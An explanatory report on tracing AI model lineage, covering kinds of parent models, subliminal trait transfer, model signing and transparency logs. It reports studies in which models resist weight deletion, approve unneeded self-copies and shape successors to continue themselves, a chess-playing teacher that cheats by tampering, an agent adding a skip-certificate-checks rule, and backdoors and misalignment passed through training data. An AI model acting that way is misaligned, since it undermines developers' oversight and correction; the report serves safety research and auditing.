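# Tracking which AI models made which: lineage records, code audits and approval of successor AI systems

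## What is the lineage of an AI system?

The lineage of an AI system is the chain of models, data, code and decisions from which its developers made it. Developers often start from a model that another organisation published, train it further on text that some other model wrote, and test it with code from an AI coding assistant. People need to know this chain to work out why a system behaves as it does, or whether a flaw in one system has spread to others. Security researchers have long studied similar chains in ordinary software, which they call supply chains, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Because some of the makers in an AI system's chain are themselves AI systems, the study of lineage also covers which models helped to make which others, and which people agreed to it.

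### Basic terms

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which a training process adjusts step by step to fit data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and a training run usually produces many. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing checkpoint further on a smaller dataset, to suit it to a task or a way of answering. It can change all the weights, or leave them frozen and train a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained with. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Merging* combines the weights of several checkpoints, for example by averaging them, with no further training. An *agent* is a model inside a software loop that lets it run commands, edit files, call other programs and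 start further agents.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) represents lineage as a *lineage graph*, in which the points are artefacts and the arrows are transformations. An artefact is any persistent object that software in the supply chain produces or uses, such as a dataset, a script or a set of weights. A transformation is a process that makes new artefacts from existing ones. A system is traceable if somebody can list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any artefact in it.

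Engineers need to know a system's ancestors to find the source of a defect, and they need to know the descendants of any input that turns out to be bad. Stable Diffusion and many other image generators learned from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand items of child sexual abuse material in the collection and recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawals because no software connected the dataset to the models that descended from it.

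They also argue that lineage is harder to follow in AI than in ordinary software, where each program has a single parent and the same source code yields the same program every time. The single-parent claim is overstated, since ordinary software draws on many libraries, but the point about repeatability holds. Two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. An auditor can read a script and work out what it does, but cannot do the same with a file of weights, so auditing a trained model depends more on its recorded history. Developers have to record that history at the time, because they cannot recreate it later by running the training again.

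### Four kinds of parent

A model can contribute to another model without handing over any weights. No standard vocabulary covers the different cases, but four descriptive labels are enough to keep them apart:

- A **weight parent** supplies parameters. The base model in fine-tuning is one, and so is every checkpoint that goes into a merge.
- A **data parent** supplies outputs that become training data, as the teacher does in distillation.
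- A **code parent** writes code that shapes the new model, such as the training script, a data filter or a test suite.
- A **selection parent** chooses between candidates, for instance which dataset to keep or which checkpoint to release.

One model can hold several of these roles at once. A *successor* is any model or agent that an earlier AI system helped to make in any of the four ways.

AI systems can contribute to their successors at several stages of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide this research into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing code and generating or collecting datasets, and AI systems already do a good deal of both. Ranking ideas is a form of selection. The paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which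 of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

The usual documentation covers much less than this. A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. If it lists a parent, that is usually the weight parent, because anyone who loads an adapter must know the exact base checkpoint for it to work. A new model doesn't need its data parent, the model that wrote its training data, to run. Developers can also release weights without the training script, and the only record of a choice between two checkpoints may be in someone's chat log.

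Cesarano and Monperrus add commercial reasons: data licences can forbid disclosure, training procedures can be trade secrets, and openness can increase a company's legal liability. They also object that model cards, dataset cards and the proposed "bills of materials" for AI (inventories of components) each describe one artefact without connecting it to the others. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, a 2024 workshop paper, makes a similar criticism and proposes a machine-readable record that links upstream models to downstream ones. It highlights new models that take most of their design from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt), so it too focuses mainly on the weight parent. Even that link is often missing. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in which Jiang and colleagues found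 that provenance metadata was often incomplete and rarely signed.

These omissions matter more because behaviour can pass from model to model through data as well as weights. Distillation is designed to pass it through data.

### A worked example

Suppose model A writes a training script and generates a dataset. The script uses the dataset to fine-tune M, a base model whose weights anyone can download, and saves a checkpoint at intervals. A tests the checkpoints and picks the best one. A person approves this checkpoint, and it goes into use as model B. Agent C then runs on B.

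The lineage graph of B starts with two points, A and M. Arrows run from A to the script and the dataset. Arrows from the script, the dataset and M to the saved checkpoints represent the fine-tuning run. The path then goes from the checkpoints through A's choice and the person's approval to B, and a last arrow runs from B to C. The choice and the approval are separate points, as Cesarano and Monperrus recommend for promotion decisions in general, because a different threshold can change which checkpoint is put into use even when every training input stays the same.

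| Parent of B | Contribution | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| M | The weights from which fine-tuning began | Weight |
| A | The dataset | Data |
| A | The training script | Code |
| A | The choice of checkpoint | Selection |

A typical model card for B would describe it as a fine-tuned version of M and omit A, although A accounts for three of the four rows. The approval of B also belongs in the graph, although the person who gave it is not a parent, since the labels apply to models.

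This small graph is incomplete, because M and A have parents of their own. If M's developers trained it on another model's outputs, that model is also an ancestor of B. The name "A" may also be too vague, because companies that offer a model over the internet can replace it without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a measurement in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, while customers could not select the earlier version. A record that mentions only "A" doesn't identify which version wrote the dataset. The name "B" can be ambiguous too, because operators often quantise a model before they run it, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The quantised copy usually keeps the name B, though its file is different and its behaviour may differ slightly. C has B as its weight parent, and if a model wrote the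 software loop around B, C also has a code parent.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A *hash* identifies a point in a graph more reliably than a name does. It is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. Changing one weight in B changes the string, and if the formula is sound, nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same string. If the person who approved B recorded its hash, an operator can later check that C runs on the approved file. A quantised copy of B would fail this check because its contents differ.

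A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key signed a statement and that nobody has altered the statement since. The signer computes the signature from the statement using the secret key, and anyone can check it using a matching key that the signer publishes. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a specified process produced a specified output from specified inputs. An attestation for B would give the hashes of the script, the dataset, M and the finished checkpoint, state that a fine-tuning run produced the checkpoint from the other three, and be signed by the organisation that ran the job.

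A hash identifies a file but does not show how it was made. Outsiders can often check how ordinary software was made by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. This does not work for a trained model, because processors carry out calculations in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and the differences compound over millions of steps. Relying on the attestation for B therefore requires trusting its signer. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that signing standards such as SLSA and in-toto move the problem from the artefact to the signer without solving it. An attestation also covers only what its author chose to include, so an accurate one can list the script and the dataset with correct hashes but omit that A wrote both.

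### How much AI development AI now does

The largest AI developers say they now routinely use models in A's position. Their figures are self-reported and measure different things.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution pipeline has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person wrote by hand. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. That wider category matters for lineage because a training script like A's might never enter the production codebase. Much production code also has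 nothing to do with training, so neither percentage measures the AI-written share of the code behind any particular model.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, based on tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" work rated AL4, which means it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. As of August, this was 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is rated AL3 (AI collaborates under close human direction) or higher, and none is rated AL5. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*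 that the definition of AL4 does not require the person to understand the work. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measures the effort its agents contribute, and as of mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio shows how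 much work OpenAI hands to agents but gives little indication of how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

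In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited a figure of 50% for the share of new code at Google that was generated by AI. In October, Bodkin and colleagues cited company statements of 75% or more for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic workplace report, also from October, says that agents' working hours passed those of its human staff in March 2026. By August, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents under employees' direct instruction worked six times as many hours as the employees did. These agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so their hours are hard to compare with human hours. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the report also warns that more code is not necessarily better code.

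Companies' conclusions from internal data warrant some caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier findings that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A count of merged lines of code is more reliable than a survey, but it measures only quantity.

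The figures make it very likely that Claude is a code parent of new Claude models. They are much weaker evidence about data and selection. The closest evidence on selection is a test in which Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest the next step at 129 points in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off on a detour. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the human's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test measures ability and does not show how often a model's choice decides what the company trains or releases.

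### Human approval of self-improvement

The main reason to track lineage is to keep humans in control of AI development. In a 2024 consensus statement, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that an AI should never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend, could compound as models build their successors. It adds that no system yet designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

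Taken literally, the statement does not apply to the worked example, because A improved M rather than copying or improving itself. But suppose B takes over A's job and writes the script and dataset for the next model, and its successor does the same. The line of models is then improving itself, though each model has a new name. A record of weight parents would not show this, because it would list every model in the line as a descendant of M and none as a descendant of A.

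The statement requires human assistance as well as approval, but in the example a human only approves. The approver has A's test results for checkpoints produced with A's script and data. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless, and that meeting the statement's requirement takes people who understand the work and answer for it. A lineage record can't provide that understanding, but it can show the approver that the model recommending B also wrote B's script and training data. Applying a capability gate, a rule that withholds permission to train or release a model until it passes a stated test, requires the same information about whoever ran the test.

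## What does a successor inherit from the models that made it?

Experiments since 2025 show that a model can acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when nothing in those outputs refers to the trait. In the worked example, model A wrote model B's training data, so inspecting that data is not enough to rule out B inheriting A's unwanted traits. Whether tests of B would catch them is still in dispute. If they reliably did, the company could test B thoroughly before release and ignore A.

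### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which they released in July 2025 and *Nature* published in April 2026. They made a teacher from a base model, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation starts. One such prompt told the teacher to love owls. The teacher then wrote data unrelated to owls, in the form of number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning for maths problems. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model (the student) on the remaining data, and asked the student about its favourite animal.

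For the number data, the filter kept only answers in a strict format, so the student was trained only on numbers and separators. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named it 12% of the time. The control was needed because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change how a model answers questions about animals. Students trained on code also picked up the teacher's preference.

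The same procedure transmitted misalignment. A student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers after training on number sequences, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In the reasoning experiment, they kept only reasoning traces that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. The misaligned teacher's students still became misaligned, unlike those of the other teachers.

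Cloud and colleagues checked whether the result could be explained by signs of the trait that the filter had missed. They read many examples themselves, prompted language models to classify the data, and showed a model the data as examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

They also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. For example, suppose that earlier training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. A training step then moves the student's weights by a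 positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is the same multiple of |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

The theorem covers a single small training step, and real fine-tuning takes many. It also requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Otherwise a given weight may do different jobs in the two models, and changing it in the student as it changed in the teacher has no predictable effect. Consistent with this, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, which they had to infer because the model names don't show it.

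### Triggers, cheating and other channels

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder cases than a favourite animal, which is harmless and easy to test for. In one, the teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. It answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. The students trained only on the teacher's number sequences. On average, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no names. The rate was 20.2% for female names that did not appear in the teacher's training.

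Another teacher cheated in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. Its students, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. Skills also passed from teacher to student. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated everyday instructions, and a student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the control student stayed at 26.6%.

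A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). Most of these students, those in the chess and main backdoor experiments, trained on their teacher's probabilities and not only on text. With text alone, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. A company that distils its own model has the probabilities, but an outsider who collects the model's answers over the internet often doesn't. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof and say they have not established how much such transfer matters in production.

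A model can also influence a student without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words, which a judge model with a favourite animal scored. Training then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. They compared each student with one whose judge had a different favourite, in 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals. Two combinations failed a validity check, and 17 showed transfer after a correction for multiple tests. The effects were small. To illustrate their scale, the researchers describe a shift that changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by a factor of about 1.07. In several of the successful combinations, the animal that the student actually named hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different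 model families. They also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected what students said. The study is the closest experimental evidence on selection parents, though its judges scored attempts throughout training, which gave them far more influence than a single choice between finished checkpoints would.

Unlike a learned preference, inherited code and instructions can be read by people. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites another agent. Some benchmark tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, so the agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on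 a clean benchmark. A reviewer could have found and deleted that instruction, which is impossible with a preference spread across millions of numbers.

### Transfer between different base models

If a trait could pass only between models with the same starting weights, a developer could keep a successor from inheriting it by taking training data from an unrelated model. Later studies give this approach some support, but whether it works depends on what the successor learns from.

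When students train on number sequences, a teacher's preferences transfer weakly or not at all between model families. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, exchanged number data between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals and found no transfer. A Qwen student trained on data from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect with a million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Llama student went from never naming cats to naming them in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student trained on the same data named them in 57 to 80%. Each setting had a single training run.

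*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison, using families of small open models that differ in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It counts a student as passing if, after training, the student gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student does. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed, and those that passed exceeded their matched controls by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 19% passed, by a median of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% passed, by a median of 2.5 points. Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary for a preference to transfer, although they make a very large difference.

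That difference largely disappeared when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher transmitted more than one made from the student's own base. This is partly because the teacher gives animal names some probability even where the text never mentions an animal, and the student can learn from that. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from a version of this training that used two sizes of Pythia, the transfer from the smaller model to the larger almost vanished. The method requires models that divide text into compatible tokens. Most of the detailed experiments used models of 160 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and none of the Pythia or OLMo models had been trained as chat assistants.

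Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. A blog post by draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), describes a Gemma model that answered everyday instructions while trying to convey a liking for a subject such as Stalin, New York City or Catholicism. The researchers deleted every answer in which their word filters or a second model detected the subject. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to name the subject as a favourite, about as readily as a student built on the same Gemma model. Some favoured Lenin instead of Stalin.

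Readers who commented on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* disputed whether this is the same phenomenon. They objected, it seems rightly, that ordinary text carries associations that exist in the world and so mean much the same to any model, whereas the owl numbers carry patterns particular to one model. This difference would explain why the text works across model families. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen teacher's answers to everyday instructions, and the student's letter-counting accuracy was 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, even though direct training could raise it to 80.9%. The difference would explain this result too, because skill at counting letters has no obvious associations for an unrelated model to pick up.

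In the worked example, the risk that B inherits a hidden trait from A depends heavily on whether A and M share a base model, which a model card listing only M doesn't show.

### Models that configure their own successors

In most of these experiments, the teacher had no say in how the student was trained. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked models to make that kind of decision. They fine-tuned a copy of each of five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on one of five accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process ("instance"), the model family, the model's goal, or its stable preferences. Each account had 1,200 questions and answers, which the researchers screened to exclude statements of wishes, values or intentions.

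The 25 resulting variants became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. For instance, variants that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Variants that identified with anything other than the running process approved an unnecessary copy of themselves in 42 to 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the original models.

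Three scenarios dealt with successors. In one, the model has developed a more capable successor and will soon retire, with a backup kept. It chooses whether to train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent system that puts the old model's instructions before the operator's, or as an independent system that follows the operator. In another, the model sets the mix of the successor's training data, which starts as six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different account of "I". The model can keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the data.

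| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Old model's instructions first | Follows the operator | Raised its own account in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 4% | 0% | 96% | – |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

The variants that chose continuation most often were those that identified with something a successor could share, such as a goal. The remaining scenario separated passing on what a variant identified with from passing on the belief that this was its "I". For example, the model could keep or replace its own goal in the successor, and could choose whether to train the successor to identify with that goal. The family, goal and preference variants kept their own family, goal or preferences in 94 to 98% of responses. In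 2 or 3%, they chose a successor that shared only the habit of identifying with something of that kind.

These percentages are weak evidence of how deployed systems behave. The models picked options in a written scenario, with no tools and no real successor to build. Each variant came from one training run on a small, template-based dataset. The original models are the closest to anything in use, and they gave the successor to the operator 96% of the time. They did keep their own preferences in 98% of responses in the last scenario, but its four options did not include leaving the matter to the operator. The original gpt-oss often declined to choose in that scenario and reached a decision in only 40% of its responses. The study does show that a developer can change how a model would configure its successor by training the model on bare statements of identity, which a reviewer might well consider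 harmless.

### Judging by tests or by ancestry

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that a model should be judged only by its own evaluations. Ancestors can do harm only through what they leave in the model and the software around it, and whatever they left is there to be measured. Ancestry is also a poor predictor of a model's traits. Three runs of the French backdoor experiment gave rates from 15.0% to 38.8%. In the number experiments of Tang and colleagues, most students whose teacher came from a different base model failed to beat every control student. A rule against models with a flawed ancestor would therefore reject many sound ones. Tests can also examine a model's weights as well as its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student's weights, without the training data. But this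 requires the base model for comparison, so the tester must know the weight parent.

The opposing view is that origin is evidence too, because tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. The French-speaking students would have passed any test without female names in it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case that nobody planted, in which a version of OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Standard safety evaluations missed this behaviour because they present the harmful request on its own. It came from automatically generated data used in one stage of training, and before that stage the model almost never complied. Cloud and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model behaves well only during evaluation. In the *Nature* version of their study, they suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine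 where models and training data came from, as well as how models behave.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues for a strong version of this view. Its proposed safety card makes quantitative benchmarks optional and strongly recommends disclosing a model's heritage, a principle it calls "Provenance over benchmarks". The experiments don't support ranking provenance above benchmarks, because even a perfect lineage record would not have shown whether a particular student had acquired the backdoor or how often it would answer in French.

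They also don't show that testing is enough. In the laboratory experiments, researchers found the inherited traits by testing the students, but they knew which questions to ask because they had made the teachers. A release team with no record of A lacks that knowledge. Ancestry is therefore most useful for deciding what to test for. A known flaw in A is a reason to test B for it, especially if A and M share a base model. The tests should also cover related traits, as the Lenin result suggests. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this with its finding that transfer follows clusters of traits. A clean record for A is much weaker evidence about B than a known flaw is. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could transmit very different amounts, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.

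For this purpose, a record must contain more than the teacher's name. The owl-loving teacher and its control could be the same GPT-4.1 model with different system prompts, and a record listing only "GPT-4.1" would make their datasets look identical. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and its prompts affect which traits reach the student. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) recommends that developers record the conditions under which the source model worked and audit the student at the scale of data they intend to use. None of these studies measured how much such a record would help, for example by giving it to one of two otherwise equal teams of testers and comparing their findings.

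## What can signed records prove about how a model was made?

Signing protects well against someone tampering with model B on its way to a user. It protects poorly against omissions by the company that made B, which could leave model A out of the record deliberately or by mistake, because a valid signature does not make the record true or complete.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper whose editors work at Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, sorts signed claims about models into three types. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim identifies the process and inputs used to make the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. For all three, the user first decides whether to trust the signer and then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user knows which signer to stop trusting.

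### Hashing and signing the files

A released model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The developer lists the hash of every file in a *manifest* and signs the manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, users would have to check many signatures and could end up with files from different versions. To verify the model, a user hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The developer can also compute a single *root hash* from the manifest, which other documents can use to identify the whole model.

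OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, stores the manifest and its signature in a file separate from the model. According to OpenSSF, this lets users verify a model without modifying or repackaging it. The format works with a company's existing keys or with Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

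Sigstore avoids long-lived secret keys, which thieves can steal and use to sign malicious files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the training job presents a token identifying the job or a developer, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. IBM's *Signature verification* page explains how users can verify a Granite model. They download the files, check that none is missing, extra or changed, and tell the software which signer to expect, in this case granite.preview@ibm.com.

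The identity in the certificate can hide an AI system's part in the work. If A started the training job under a developer's login, the certificate would name the developer.

A signature made at publication doesn't rule out that an insider changed the weights after training ended. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication. In the worked example, the training job would sign each checkpoint when saving it, before A tested any of them.

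### Recording the process and the components

Two older projects from ordinary software offer ways to record how a file was made. The in-toto framework produces a signed record of each step in a process, listing the files that went in ("materials") and came out ("products"), with their hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build process by level, and each higher level gives stronger assurance that nobody has tampered with the software and that users can trace it to its source. OMS already writes its manifest as an in-toto statement, so a developer could add a model card or a description of the training run to the same signed document.

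A bill of materials for an AI system can list datasets, base models, software libraries and their versions. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as inventories of ordinary software and now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations use them, and cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. It also describes a tool that generates inventories for models on Hugging Face from the information that uploaders provide. The tool does not monitor training, so its inventories are only as accurate as that information.

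No single layer covers a model's whole life. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored model files but does not cover the provenance of training data or the model's outputs. Sharif proposes a chain of attestations from the training data through quantisation and deployment to each output. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* instead takes a system for detecting tampering with media files and extends it to datasets, software and models.

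### Publishing to an append-only log

A signature stops outsiders from altering a record, but the signer can sign a different one. Suppose the company publishes a record for B that names A as the author of its training data. The company later learns that A was misaligned and signs a new record that omits A. Both signatures are valid, and a user who sees only the new record has no reason to doubt it.

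A *transparency log* makes such a change visible, because anybody can add an entry but nobody can remove or edit one without detection. The usual design is a tree of hashes. Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and let H be the hash formula. The log's operator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

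If the operator later edits the second entry, h₂ changes, and so do H(h₁, h₂) and the root. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the log no longer matches it. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₁ and H(h₃, h₄), from which a user can recompute the root. This *proof of inclusion* stays short as the log grows, with about 20 hashes for a million entries. The operator can also prove that a longer log contains all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

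Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a model's signature against Sigstore's log, Rekor. According to its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, which implements OMS, automatically checks the proof that a signature is in the log. The documentation also advises signers to watch the log for signatures in their name that they did not make, which could reveal a rogue insider.

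If the company had logged both of its records for B, an investigator could see that it had changed its account, and when. The log would not show which account was true, or reveal A if the company had never named it. If the log held only signatures and certificates, as in Sigstore's design for models, the investigator would also need a copy of the records. The log's operator could still show different logs to different people, so users have to compare the roots they receive to detect this.

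### The chain of attestations for model B

These formats leave the signer a lot of freedom over what to record about training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a specific list of training and release claims. The training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run itself (its times, logs and output hashes). The release claims cover the model's identity, file format, embedded code, security scans, evaluation results and the permissions it needs. This is a position paper and the proposal has not yet been tested, but the list works as a set of fields for B.

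| Signed statement | Main fields | What somebody must add to show the parents |
|---|---|---|
| M's files | File hashes; publisher's identity | M's own parents |
| Dataset | Hash; name and version; sampling policy | A as author; A's version, prompts and settings |
| Training run | Hashes of dataset, script and checkpoints; configuration; software; settings and random seeds; hardware; times; log checksum | M's root hash; A as author of the script |
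| Tests | Hashes of checkpoint and test set; scores | A as tester; scores of the rejected checkpoints |
| Choice and approval | Hash of the chosen checkpoint; decision | Hashes of the other candidates; A's choice and its criterion; the approver |
| Release of B | Root hash; name and version; format; scans; test summary | Links to the earlier statements |
| Quantised copy | Hash of the copy; tool and settings | B's root hash |

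Hashes link the statements. The dataset's hash appears in its own statement and in the one about the training run, and the chosen checkpoint's hash appears in every statement from the run to the release. A reader can therefore trace the copy that agent C runs on back to M and the dataset.

The list from Tan and colleagues has no entry for the weights training started from. M is the one parent that an ordinary model card would mention, but a record based on this list includes it only if the configuration file names it or the company adds a field. The Coalition for Secure AI's broader idea of a provenance claim covers all the inputs to the process, so it would include M.

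The hashes exactly identify the dataset and script that A wrote, so nobody could swap either undetected, but no standard field lists A as the author. The script's version history might list an account, but that account could belong to the person who ran A.

The record needs more than A's name, because a teacher's prompts can change what its student inherits. If the company runs A on its own machines, it can record A's root hash along with the prompts and settings for each batch of data. If it uses A over the internet, it has no file to hash. It can record the name, version and date the provider gives, but it has to trust that the provider kept the same model under that name throughout.

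A's choice of checkpoint is the easiest contribution to leave unrecorded, because the finished model doesn't depend on a record of the rejected candidates. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that checks the claims attached to an artefact before the artefact is used or enters training, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for review. The gate keeps a machine-readable record of each decision and any missing evidence. This would document B's approval, but to document A's selection, the company would have to run every checkpoint through the gate or have A sign a list of the candidates and their scores.

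### How a child's record should refer to its parent's signature

Anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantises a signed model has to give the result a new signature, because its files have changed. Maruseac, a Google engineer and an editor of the Coalition for Secure AI's paper, recommends checking a model's signature before using it as an input to another model. The paper calls the next step "signature chaining", in which a model's signature verifiably links it to the models it depends on. The paper does not specify what the new model's record should contain about the parent model's signature, and the obvious options have drawbacks.

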